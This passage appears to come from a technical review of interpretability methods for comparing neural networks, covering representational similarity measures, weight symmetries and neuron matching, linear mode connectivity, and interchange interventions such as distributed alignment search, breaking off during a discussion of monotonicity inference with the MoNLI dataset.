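The last row is the most contentious because the next layer's weights can compensate for any stretching. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method, is unaffected by any invertible linear transformation, including stretching. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any measure with this property gives the same score to every layer with at least as many neurons as there are test inputs, which makes it useless for comparing such layers. They also compared ten image classifiers that differed only in their random initial weights. For each layer of one network, the most similar layer of another should be the one in the same position. CKA identified that layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 15.1% for the best measure based on CCA.

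CKA has the opposite weakness, in that it can miss large changes. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) took the last layer of BERT, a language model, and deleted its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most, starting with the weakest. They measured how many they had to delete before the change scored as larger than the usual difference between two BERT models trained from different random starts. With CKA, they had to delete 97% of the components, by which point a probe for whether a sentence was positive or negative had fallen from 80% to 63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. With Procrustes distance, the threshold was about 85%, when the probe's accuracy was 70%. With a version of CCA it was about 55%, but that measure also scored the same layer in two separately trained models as less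 alike than very different layers of one model. Ding and colleagues favour Procrustes distance as a compromise.

A score from any of these measures is hard to interpret by itself. The invented layer and its rescaled version encode the same two variables and produce the same outputs, but their CKA is 0.80 and their RSA correlation is 0.37. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) proposes a stricter measure that matches individual neurons and is sensitive to rotations. This measure is useful for studying what single neurons respond to, but it would rate two layers as different if they spread the same variables across their neurons in different ways.

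### Easy features dominate the geometry

The parity neuron in the invented layer was weaker by design, but trained networks often have a similar imbalance. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a four-layer network to answer two questions about lists of 32 ones and zeros. The easy question was what value a particular input had, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned to answer both perfectly on new lists. Each answer was one linear step from the last hidden layer, so the two features had equivalent roles there.

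In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) then predicted that layer's activations from each feature, the same backward test that Kutluozen and colleagues used. The easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. The easy feature's share kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was learning the hard one.

The network used the hard feature even though it was weak. Pushing the activations along the hard feature's direction reversed the network's hard answers and left the easy ones unchanged, and pushing along the easy feature's direction did the opposite. Reversing the hard answers took a smaller push. But when the researchers kept only the two strongest principal components, the network still answered the easy question perfectly and did no better than chance on the hard one.

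Part of the imbalance comes from the order in which the network learns the features. When it learned the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close. Another part arises because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. For example, it can find the exclusive-or of two bits by checking that at least one is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or by checking separately for 1, 0 and for 0, 1. These methods have different intermediate values and produce different geometries. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and also counted variance from every possible pattern of its four inputs, the gap disappeared.

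The imbalance distorts comparisons between networks. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on various pairs of features, with five runs for each pair, and compared them using RSA. Two networks that both computed hard features could score as less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy ones. Replacing ordinary distance with cosine distance, which depends on the angle between responses, gave much the same result. Some of this dissimilarity may be informative, because two networks that compute the exclusive-or in different ways do use different algorithms. But an RSA score mixes such differences with differences in how strongly the networks represent each feature.

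*What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) reports similar results for networks that classified images by shape, texture or colour. The average RSA correlation was 0.624 between two networks trained on shape, but only 0.408 between two trained on texture, which was harder to learn. Two untrained networks had a correlation of 0.619. A network trained on one of the tasks was more similar to an untrained network than to one trained on another task. In a separate experiment with binary inputs, a network that learned both an easy and a hard feature closely resembled networks that learned only the easy one.

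The bias sometimes favours the harder feature. In one experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, residual networks, whose connections can skip layers, represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn. Some combinations of training methods also produced a slight bias towards hard features, so researchers can't correct for the bias with a fixed adjustment for difficulty.

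The 2025 paper suggests that dominant easy features could also explain why very different network architectures match the brain about equally well. If so, the IT result would be weaker evidence of a shared way of recognising objects than it appears. Interventions don't fully solve this problem, because researchers usually intervene on features they have already found with methods such as regression or clustering, which can also favour the dominant features. An intervention may therefore confirm that those features matter and still miss others.

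### One function with many geometries

These experiments concern what networks tend to learn. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, instead ask mathematically which geometries are possible for a given function, meaning a mapping from inputs to outputs. They study networks with two layers of weights and no non-linear step:

y = W₂W₁x

The hidden activations are h = W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activations to Qh but leaves the output the same, because Q⁻¹Q cancels. The distances between responses all stay the same if Q is a rotation, but not if it stretches some directions more than others. Doubling the parity neuron's activations was an example of such a stretch.

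Braun and colleagues worked out every pair of weight matrices that solves a task as well as possible and divided the solutions into four types, two of which allow almost any hidden geometry. In a task with 16 items arranged in a family tree of categories, such as plants and animals, they found a perfect solution in which the hidden responses formed a picture of an elephant. The distances between items depended on the picture and did not reflect the categories.

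In the other two types, the training data completely determine the table of similarities between responses, so each type has only one possible geometry. One type minimizes the sum of the squared weights, and the other minimizes the sum of the squared hidden activations and squared output weights. In the family-tree task, the similarities in both types reflected the categories. Networks of the same type can still have different neurons, but they differ only by a rotation or reflection of the hidden space.

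To see how this affects RSA, the team let the weights of small networks drift at random while the networks kept solving their task perfectly. When a network was free to take almost any geometry, its RSA scores rose and fell unpredictably, even against a network that computed the same function. Scores within each restricted type stayed constant. Networks of different restricted types matched imperfectly even when they computed the same function, because each type has its own geometry.

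The dissociation also occurs in nonlinear networks. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits. They altered its weights until its hidden responses to 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the digit it chose for any training image. They could also disrupt the geometry while keeping every output exactly the same, for example by adding neurons that had no effect on the output.

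These results are about function, and two networks with the same function may use different algorithms. Differences in geometry sometimes reveal the algorithm, as with the two ways to compute an exclusive-or. But stretching a layer changes its geometry even though the layer still encodes the same variables along identifiable directions and the next layer still uses them in the same way. On the parts-based view, the algorithm is unchanged, so RSA can separate networks that should count as the same. It can also miss a difference in algorithm, because two networks may have identical hidden responses and combine them differently in later layers.

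### The case for using geometry anyway

Real networks may not vary as much as this freedom allows. Braun and colleagues show that when the weights are subject to random noise, the linear networks with the smallest expected error all have the same geometry. Noise in the inputs doesn't have this effect, and neither does requiring the network to perform well on new data. Before they altered it, their digit network, trained from small initial weights, had a geometry that reflected the digit classes. So a similarity between two trained networks may well reflect their task, although the researchers warn against assuming this without a specific reason.

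Kriegeskorte and Douglas defend RSA on different grounds. RSA constrains a model more strongly than a decoding study does, because it tests a prediction about the whole space of responses rather than testing for particular information. They accept that matching a brain region to human labels for images only describes what the region represents. RSA becomes more useful when the candidates are models that perform the task, because researchers can then reject those with the wrong geometry. This use is sensible, provided that the candidates differ in geometry for reasons related to their algorithms.

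Geometry also gives some evidence about the information available to later layers. In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) prove that the Procrustes distance between two suitably scaled layers limits how much the results of decoding from them can differ on average. Because this limit applies to the average, the results may still differ for the one variable that matters, such as a carried digit that accounts for little of the variance, even when the distance is small.

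### Comparing how activity changes over time

The measures described so far treat responses as a fixed set of points, but much of a recurrent network's algorithm lies in how its activity changes over time. For example, one network might receive an animal's heading as an input and copy it onto a ring of neurons, while another stores the heading itself and updates it after each turn. Both could show the same bump of activity and have the same geometry in the light, but only the second would keep the bump in the dark.

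*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) compares recurrent networks of several architectures trained on the same three tasks. Both CKA and a version of CCA grouped networks that had learned the same task by architecture. The paper also examines each network's fixed points, the states in which its activity stays constant unless the input changes. The arrangement of these points and the transitions between them were often the same across architectures. For instance, in a task that requires remembering a few recent signals, a network can have one fixed point for each possible combination. This analysis comes closer to describing an algorithm than a similarity score does, because it identifies the stored states and what moves the network between them.

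Dynamical similarity analysis, introduced in 2023, gives a single score for how similar two networks' dynamics are. For each network, it finds a linear rule that predicts the next state from a short history of activity. Including the history helps a linear rule approximate nonlinear dynamics. The method then rotates one rule to match the other as closely as possible, much as Procrustes distance does with responses, and measures the remaining difference. It can distinguish networks that pass through similar states but follow different rules. Like RSA between networks, it can identify the algorithm only if one of the networks is a model whose algorithm is already known.

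## Comparing weights between networks

A network's weights determine what it does with every input, so comparing weights could reveal differences that don't show up in the activations on a chosen set of test inputs. But two networks can compute the same function in the same way and still have very different weights.

### Same function, different weights

Take a network with two inputs, two ReLU neurons and one output. The first neuron has incoming weights of 2 and 1 and an outgoing weight of 3. The second has incoming weights of −1 and 2 and an outgoing weight of −1. If both inputs are 1, the activations are 3 and 1, and the output is 3 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 8.

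Swapping the two neurons, along with their weights, changes only the order of the terms in the output's sum. Researchers call this permutation symmetry. ReLU networks also have a scaling symmetry, because multiplying a ReLU neuron's input by a positive number multiplies its activation by the same number. Multiplying the first neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 raises its activation from 3 to 30, but the neuron still adds 30 × 0.3 = 9 to the output.

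| Network | First neuron: incoming; outgoing | Second neuron: incoming; outgoing | Output for 1, 1 | Cosine similarity with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 1; 3 | −1, 2; −1 | 8 | 1 |
| Neurons swapped | −1, 2; −1 | 2, 1; 3 | 8 | −0.30 |
| First neuron scaled | 20, 10; 0.3 | −1, 2; −1 | 8 | 0.57 |

The last column treats each network's six weights as a vector and gives the cosine of the angle between the vectors. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The three networks give the same output for every input, but someone comparing only their raw weights might think they compute different functions.

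Larger networks have far more equivalent versions. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) calculate in *Git Re-Basin* that a three-layer network 512 neurons wide has about 10^3498 equivalent orderings of its neurons. Only the randomness in training determines which ordering a network ends up with.

### Matching the neurons

The standard remedy is to reorder one network's neurons to best match the other's. Researchers first build a matrix with a row for each neuron in one network's layer and a column for each neuron in the other's. Each entry is the similarity between two neurons, such as the cosine similarity of their incoming weights. Researchers then look for the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity.

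Matching the most similar pair of neurons first doesn't always give the highest total similarity. Suppose neuron A1 has a similarity of 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, while A2 has a similarity of 0.7 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. Matching A1 with B1 leaves only B2 for A2, for a total of 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0. Matching A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5. The Hungarian algorithm finds the matching with the highest total without trying every ordering. Researchers then reorder the second network's neurons to fit that matching, moving their outgoing weights too, and compute the cosine similarity between the reordered weights and the first network's weights. Morrison and colleagues used this procedure on their 2x + 2 networks.

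In the table, matching raises the swapped network's similarity from −0.30 to 1. The scaled network stays at 0.57 because its neurons were already in the right order. Dividing each neuron's incoming weights by their length and multiplying its outgoing weights by the same amount removes the difference in scale.

Matching is harder in deep networks because the order of the units in one layer affects the incoming weights of the next. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that finding the best order for every layer at once is NP-hard if there are more than two layers of weights, so no known method can do it efficiently in general. Their algorithm finds the best order for one layer while holding the others fixed, moves to another layer, and repeats until nothing changes. It usually takes seconds or minutes, but it can stop at an order that isn't the best overall. A low similarity between two networks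 may therefore mean only that the algorithm didn't find the best order.

One can also match neurons by their activations on the same inputs. Each layer then becomes a separate problem that the Hungarian algorithm can solve exactly, but the result again depends on the choice of inputs. In Ainsworth and colleagues' experiments with image classifiers, the two methods performed about equally well.

### Extra symmetries in transformers

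A transformer's attention heads decide which earlier items in a sequence to draw on. Each head multiplies an item's vector by one table of weights to get a query and by another to get a key, and the dot product of one item's query with another item's key determines how much information passes between them. Doubling every query and halving every key changes nothing. More generally, if W_Q and W_K are the two tables and M is any invertible matrix, then

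(W_Q M)(W_K M⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ

where M⁻ᵀ is the inverse of M with its rows and columns swapped. Only the product of the two tables matters. The same is true of the tables that determine what information a head copies and where it writes the result.

*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) and *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) set out the main symmetries.

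| Part of the transformer | Change that leaves the function the same |
|---|---|
| Neurons in a feed-forward layer | Reordering them, and in some designs rescaling them |
| Attention heads in a layer | Reordering them |
| Queries and keys in one head | Applying an invertible matrix to one and undoing it in the other |
| Values and outputs in one head | The same |
| Residual stream, the vector that every layer reads and adds to | Rotating it in all layers at once |

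The last symmetry holds exactly only for one kind of normalisation, but researchers can rewrite most other transformers into that form.

Position encoding can remove some of this freedom. Many recent language models use rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on an item's position. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) proves that M can then only rotate and scale each pair of coordinates separately. For a head with 64 coordinates, this leaves 64 adjustable numbers instead of 4,096. The paper also proves that, apart from exceptional cases, if two such attention layers compute exactly the same function, their weights differ only by these symmetries and the order of the heads.

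Theus and colleagues compare heads by their products, which avoids the problem of M, and match them with the Hungarian algorithm. They align the residual streams with a single rotation, calculated as in Procrustes distance but from weights instead of activations. Tran and colleagues add a step that aligns the separate tables inside each matched pair of heads. This step matters when averaging the weights. *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment* (2026) points out that averaging the tables separately can destroy a computation that two heads share.

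### The straight line between two networks

Cosine similarity gives every weight the same importance per unit of size, whatever it does. A different test asks whether networks part-way between the two still work. If θ_A and θ_B are the two networks' weights, the networks on the straight line between them have the weights

θ(t) = (1 − t)θ_A + tθ_B, with t between 0 and 1

The loss L measures how badly a network performs. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on the line exceeds a weighted average of the losses at its ends:

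barrier = max over t of [L(θ(t)) − (1 − t)L(θ_A) − tL(θ_B)]

If the barrier is about zero, the networks are linearly mode connected. Permutation symmetry alone can create a barrier. In the network halfway between the original network in the first table and its swapped copy, each neuron has incoming weights of 0.5 and 1.5 and an outgoing weight of 1. For the input 1, 1, this network outputs 4, while the original and the copy both output 8.

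Early work found linear connectivity between networks that had shared the start of their training. According to *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity* (2024), sharing about the first 10% of training is usually enough, even if the networks then see their examples in different orders. In 2021, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that most independently trained networks are also linearly connected once their neurons are reordered to match. Ainsworth and colleagues supported this by matching two separately trained residual networks so that the barrier between them disappeared. They also constructed working solutions that no reordering can connect, so connectivity depends on which solutions training reaches.

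Connectivity is relevant to algorithms because averaging the weights mixes what the matched neurons do. If one neuron carries a digit and its counterpart does something else, their average will probably do neither job well. A low barrier therefore suggests that the matched parts have compatible roles, and a high one suggests they may not.

### Two strategies in language classifiers

*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) found that barriers can separate networks that generalise differently. The study used 100 copies of BERT, each fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final classifier.

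Such networks often rely on shortcuts. One is to answer yes whenever the second sentence uses only words from the first, which fails on pairs such as "The dog scared the cat" and "The cat scared the dog". Juneja and colleagues tested for this shortcut with sentence pairs on which it always gives the wrong answer. They also used ordinary test sentences to measure the largest barrier on any stretch of the line between every two networks, and grouped the networks by these values.

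| | Larger group | Smaller group (12 networks) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary pairs | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Accuracy on pairs where the word-overlap shortcut fails | 30.1% | 9.6% |

The two groups had nearly the same ordinary accuracy, but the smaller group relied on the shortcut much more often. The larger group was still wrong about most of these pairs, and it did worse than the smaller group on a test of another shortcut, which assumes that any complete phrase in the first sentence must be true. Using that shortcut requires some sensitivity to sentence structure, so Juneja and colleagues describe the larger group as aware of syntax and the smaller one as treating sentences as unordered sets of words. Networks near the middle of a group moved further into it as training continued.

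The pattern was weaker elsewhere. Copies of BERT trained to recognise duplicate questions also formed two groups, but their average scores on the special test were close, at 0.436 and 0.424. In a grammar task, only one network out of 48 was separate from the rest. RoBERTa, a similar model with longer pretraining, had barriers of about the same size but formed no clear groups. The plain distance between two networks' weights also predicted the strategies well, so it's unclear how much the barriers add to the prediction.

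### Planted cues in image classifiers

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) deliberately trained networks to use different strategies. They added a small box to photographs from ten classes, with the box's position indicating the class. Networks trained on these images relied on the box, while networks trained on the ordinary photographs ignored it. The straight line between the two kinds of network had a loss barrier even after the researchers reordered the neurons, but they found a simple curve between the networks along which the loss stayed low.

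They then took networks that relied on the box and fine-tuned them on 2,500 photographs without boxes. If the fine-tuned network was still linearly connected to the original, it usually still relied on the box. With a high learning rate, which makes each training step larger, a barrier appeared between the two networks and the fine-tuned one stopped relying on the box. They used this finding in a method for changing a network's strategy, which penalises the network for staying linearly connected to its old weights and for having different average activations for images with and without boxes. The table gives the accuracy of networks whose original training set had boxes in 60% of its images.

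| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning, medium learning rate | Fine-tuning that creates a barrier |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in the correct position | 98.4% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random position | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Correct box, but an unrelated photograph | 83.4% | 8.8% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the network still followed the box even when the photograph contradicted it. The new method removed this dependence almost completely. The method needed both penalties because a barrier makes the network change its strategy but doesn't determine the new one.

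Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two networks must use different mechanisms if no symmetry makes them linearly connected. They define a mechanism by the features of the input that affect a network's performance, such as shape or background. A mechanism in this sense is much coarser than an algorithm. A network that doubles its input and then adds 2 depends on the input in exactly the same way as one that adds 1 and then doubles, so the two have the same mechanism.

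The converse of the conjecture is false, as Lubana and colleagues acknowledge, and the same two procedures show why. Suppose each network has one hidden neuron without a ReLU. The first computes h = 2x and outputs h + 2, while the second computes h = x + 1 and outputs 2h. Rescaling the second network's neuron gives h = 2x + 2 and an output of h, so the networks now differ only in whether they add the 2 when computing h or when computing the output. The network halfway between them adds 1 at each step. Every network on the line between them outputs 2x + 2, so the barrier is zero even though the algorithms are different.

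### Barriers that disappear with better matching

Later work has shown how much a barrier depends on the search for symmetries. Theus and colleagues used learned matching, which starts from a match between the weights and adjusts it to reduce the loss on the line. Li and Shen adjusted both networks instead of one. The adjustments used only symmetries, so they didn't change either network's function. The table compares the barriers.

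| Networks compared | No matching | Weight matching | Learned matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformers (Theus and colleagues) | 1.69 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Six-layer GPT-2 models (Theus and colleagues) | 4.35 | 1.57 | 0.41 |
| Large vision transformers (Li and Shen) | 6.47 | 6.48 | 0.66 |
| Pythia language models, 160 million weights (Li and Shen) | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 |

With weight matching alone, the Pythia models look almost entirely disconnected. Better matching doesn't always remove the barrier, however. Li and Shen report a much higher barrier for OLMo-7B than for the similarly sized Pythia-6.9B. Tran and colleagues, who matched weights without learning from the loss, found no linear connectivity between fully retrained transformers on large image and text datasets. They note that this doesn't prove no connection exists, because there is generally no way to certify that a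 match is the best possible.

This makes a barrier weaker evidence that two networks use different mechanisms. Juneja and colleagues looked for a better order of neurons within each attention head and found none, but they did not search the other transformer symmetries. A barrier can also arise because averaging the weights disturbs the distribution of activations. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which this happened and correcting the scale of the activations restored connectivity.

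### From groups to algorithms

As with RSA, even a perfect grouping would not identify the algorithm each group uses. Juneja and colleagues could describe their two groups only because they had test sentences that distinguished between the shortcuts, and Lubana and colleagues knew their networks' strategies because they had planted the cues. For an unfamiliar network, researchers can instead try to read the algorithm directly from the weights, as others have done for modular addition.

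Two layers with a high similarity can also differ in an important way. If each has 1,000 weights of equal size and they differ only in the sign of one, their cosine similarity is 0.998, but that one weight might determine whether the network carries a digit.

Conversely, networks with different weights can carry out the same steps. One can split a ReLU neuron with an outgoing weight of 3 into two copies with outgoing weights of 1 and 2. The network computes the same values and uses them in the same way, but a one-to-one matching leaves one copy without a partner. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in transformers trained from different random starts. Their activations matched after a rotation, but their weights did not match even after a search through reorderings, rotations and rescalings, because each component could behave the same way with several settings of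 its weights. This result is compatible with Tran and colleagues' proof, which covers attention layers that agree exactly on every possible input.

*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) compares networks without matching their parts. Its measure, tensor similarity, is calculated from the weights but doesn't change under weight symmetries. It applies only to tensor-based models, where it tracked changes during training more faithfully than existing measures did. Because it measures whether two functions are equivalent, it would treat the two procedures for 2x + 2 as identical if applied to whole networks. To distinguish them, researchers would first have to find the parts that compute the intermediate values, then compare those parts.

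## Matching steps to subspaces by intervention, and the case of monotonicity inference

Decoding, representational geometry and weight similarity can all point to a part that looks right but has no effect on the network's answers. To check whether a part carries out a step of an algorithm, researchers change the part and compare the result with the algorithm's prediction. Much of this work has used natural language inference, in which a network judges whether one sentence follows from another. One case, on how the word "not" reverses such inferences, shows that the method can work well but that a perfect score can easily mislead.

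### Swapping a step between two inputs

An interchange intervention needs two inputs, a base and a source, and a proposed match between a variable in the algorithm and a part of the network. Researchers run the algorithm on the source and note the variable's value. They then run it on the base with the variable set to that value, which gives a predicted output. To make the same change in the network, they record the part's activations on the source, then run the network on the base and overwrite the part's activations with the recorded ones before the later layers run. The swap succeeds if the network gives the predicted output.

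The earlier example of adding three numbers, from the 2021 paper by Geiger and colleagues, shows how to interpret the result of a swap. With 1, 2, 3 as the base and 4, 5, 6 as the source, replacing the base's intermediate sum with the source's should give (4 + 5) + 3 = 12. If the network also outputs 12 after the corresponding swap, it has combined the source's first two numbers with the base's third. If the swapped part has no effect, the output stays at 6, and if it holds the whole total, the output changes to 15.

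One successful swap could be luck, but with single digits there are 1,000 possible inputs, and so a million ordered pairs of base and source to test. If the swap succeeds for every pair, both for the intermediate sum and for the part that holds the third number, the algorithm describes the network exactly at this level of detail. This rarely happens with trained networks, so researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps that succeed.

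Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define IIA formally and note that it equals ordinary accuracy if the base and the source are always the same input. IIA therefore extends accuracy to combinations of values that no single input produces. The number of combinations grows quickly. In their example of four objects, each with one of three shapes, there are 81 inputs but 6,561 ways to swap one variable and 531,441 ways to swap two variables from two different sources.

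If the base and the source have the same value for the variable, the swap shouldn't change the output, so even a part that does nothing will pass the test. IIA is therefore more informative when many of the swaps should change the output.

### A logical tree in BERT

The 2021 paper's main experiment used pairs of sentences with several quantifiers. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". A tree-shaped logical procedure gives the right answer for every pair. It compares each word in one sentence with the corresponding word in the other, then combines the results into relations between larger and larger phrases until it has the relation between the whole sentences.

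Geiger and colleagues trained BERT and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, on this task. Both were over 99% accurate on the training examples, but on new ones BERT scored 88.5% and the LSTM 46.3%. The researchers suspected that BERT did better because it had learned something like the tree.

They tested one node of the tree at a time, using an algorithm in which that node's relation was the only intermediate variable. They took 1,000 examples that the network answered correctly and tried every ordered pair of examples at each of many locations, where a location was the vector for one word at one layer. No location worked for every pair, so they looked for the largest set of examples in which swaps between any two members succeeded in both directions and at least one swap changed the answer. For almost all nodes, they found a location in BERT with a sizeable set. The sets for the LSTM were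 much smaller.

The experiment also included probes, which could read the relation between the two sentences' object phrases from nearly every location. Swaps worked at only a few, so relying on the probes would greatly overstate how many locations mattered to the answer. Swaps worked best in BERT's fourth layer, at the adjective in the first sentence's object.

The contrast between the networks is weaker evidence than it may seem. The LSTM hadn't learned the task, so we would expect it to lack the steps of a correct solution, and its failure is little evidence about whether a successful network could use other steps. The training data also gave both networks a strong hint, because besides whole sentences it included pairs of matching phrases labelled with their relations, which are the values that the tree computes at its nodes. Without these pairs, BERT scored only 54.5%. The experiment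 therefore shows that BERT came to use some of the relations it was trained on, but not that it would have found them from whole sentences alone.

### Learning which directions to swap

These swaps replaced a word's whole vector, which may contain several variables. Swapping single neurons is more precise, but it works only if each variable has neurons of its own. Searching through groups of neurons also takes too long. A layer of 32 neurons has about 600 million possible groups of 16, and testing them all at about a second each would take 19 years.

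Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to solve both problems. DAS rotates the layer's activations, swaps some of the rotated coordinates and rotates the result back:

h′ = R⁻¹[(I − P)Rh_b + PRh_s]

Here h_b and h_s are the layer's activations for the base and the source, and R is the rotation. P keeps the coordinates assigned to the variable and sets the others to zero, while I − P does the reverse. So h′ takes the variable's coordinates from the source and the rest from the base. The network then runs its remaining layers on h′.

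DAS finds R by gradient descent, the method that normally trains a network's weights. Each training example consists of a base, a source and the output the algorithm predicts after the swap. DAS performs the swap with the current R, measures how far the network's output is from the prediction, and adjusts R to reduce the difference. Neither the network nor the algorithm changes. On the 32-neuron layer, this took about eight minutes.

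DAS has to find directions that change the output in the right way, whereas a probe can succeed with information that the network doesn't use. But the DAS search is so flexible that it sometimes creates a false match.

Researchers must choose the layer and the number of coordinates themselves. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), which applies DAS to large language models, notes that the standard version requires a manual search for the right number. A later version, Boundless DAS, learns the number during training. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, credits a 2023 study by Wu and colleagues with making these interventions practical for large language models.

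In principle, R could be any invertible transformation that gradient descent can train. Geiger and colleagues used rotations partly because they are much easier to compute. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) later tried more complex maps, which make false matches more likely.

### A network rotated by 20 degrees

The 2023 DAS paper uses a very small network to show why the rotation matters. The network receives two inputs, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and decides whether both are true. Its two neurons have no ReLU:

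h₁ = x₁ cos 20° − x₂ sin 20°

h₂ = x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°

The output is h₁ + h₂ − 1.8, and the answer is true if this is positive.

| Inputs | First neuron | Second neuron | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, false | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | False |
| False, true | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | False |
| True, false | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | False |
| True, true | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | True |

The candidate algorithm copies each input into a separate variable and then checks whether both variables are true. Suppose the first neuron matches the first variable. With "false, true" as the base and "true, true" as the source, the swap makes the algorithm's first variable true. Its second is already true, so the algorithm outputs true. In the network, the first neuron changes from −0.34 to 0.60 and the second stays at 0.94. The network's output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which means false, so the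 first neuron does not match the first variable.

The weights have rotated the inputs by 20 degrees, so each of the algorithm's variables is spread over both neurons. Rotating the activations back by the same angle makes the first coordinate equal the first input and the second coordinate equal the second. The base becomes (0, 1) and the source (1, 1), so swapping in the source's first coordinate gives (1, 1). Rotating forwards again gives activations of 0.60 and 1.28, and the network outputs true. Every other swap now succeeds as well.

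The failed match still has an IIA of 0.94, because only one of the 16 possible swaps of the first neuron fails, the one above. The algorithm answers false after 12 of the 16 swaps, and most parts of the network would get those right. Only four swaps should change the answer, and three of them succeed. A wrong match can therefore have an IIA this high if the test contains mostly easy swaps.

### Two comparisons, stored separately

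Geiger and colleagues then used DAS on a trained network whose algorithm they did not know. The task was a version of the earlier pair-matching problem with arbitrary objects in place of ones and zeros. The network received two pairs of objects, with each object represented by a random vector, and had to output true if the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. If only one pair matched, the correct output was false. The right answer is therefore true for P, P, Q, Q, where both pairs match, and for P, Q, R, S, where neither does, but false for P, Q, R, R. The network, which had three layers of ReLU neurons, learned to do this perfectly, even for objects that were not in its training data.

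They compared three algorithms. The first is the earlier pair-matching algorithm, whose two intermediate variables record whether each pair matches. The second keeps only the variable for the first pair. The third has a single intermediate variable, the identity of the first object, and computes everything else in the final step. The answers were balanced, so guessing would score about 0.5.

| Intermediate variables | Best IIA, layer 1 | Best IIA, layer 2 | Best IIA, layer 3 |
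|---|---|---|---|
| Both verdicts | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| First pair's verdict | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| First object's identity | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

In the first layer, DAS found a perfect match for the algorithm with both verdicts. The match used 8 of the 16 rotated coordinates for each verdict, but 2 for each were enough to score 0.97. Scores fell in later layers, probably because the network had begun to combine the verdicts by then.

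Neuron-by-neuron matching did much worse. A search through groups of neighbouring neurons scored at most 0.60 in the first layer. The researchers also rounded the learned rotation to the nearest assignment of whole neurons to each verdict, which scored 0.73. This higher score shows that the search was far from exhaustive, so some other grouping of neurons might have done better still.

The high score for the first pair's verdict alone is consistent with the algorithm that computes both verdicts, because computing one verdict is a less detailed version of that algorithm. The first object's identity is a better comparison, and it scored close to chance.

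A subspace that stored both objects of the first pair would also pass the swaps, since moving both objects from the source to the base moves their verdict too. To check for this, the researchers trained another rotation inside the subspace for the first verdict and looked for a smaller subspace that held the first object's identity. The best IIA was 0.51, so the network had evidently compared the objects and kept only the verdict, as the algorithm requires. DAS also failed to find a match in small networks with random weights, although it had some success in very wide ones.

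This is one of the clearest successes of the parts-based approach, although the task is artificial and the network's first layer had at most 32 neurons.

### "Not" and the direction of inference

The sentence "a man is in a taxi" entails "a man is in a car", because every taxi is a car. Replacing a word with a more general one usually preserves truth. The word "not" reverses the direction, so "the children are not holding plants" entails "the children are not holding flowers", but not the other way round. These are examples of monotonicity, which concerns when a sentence stays true after an expression in it is made more general or more specific.

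To study monotonicity inference in networks, Geiger, Richardson and Potts built MoNLI, a dataset of 2,678 sentence pairs (*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, 2020). They took sentences from SNLI, a large inference dataset, and replaced one noun in each with a more general or more specific noun. They used every pair in both directions, one an entailment and the other "neutral", meaning that the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. In 1,202 of the pairs, the noun came after "not".

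A short algorithm solves the whole dataset. It finds the relation between the two swapped words, stores it, reverses it if the sentences contain "not", and returns the result.

| Word in first sentence | Word in second sentence | Word relation | Contains "not"? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | Car | Entailment | No | Entailment |
| Sitars | Instruments | Entailment | Yes | Neutral |
| Plants | Flowers | Reverse entailment | Yes | Entailment |

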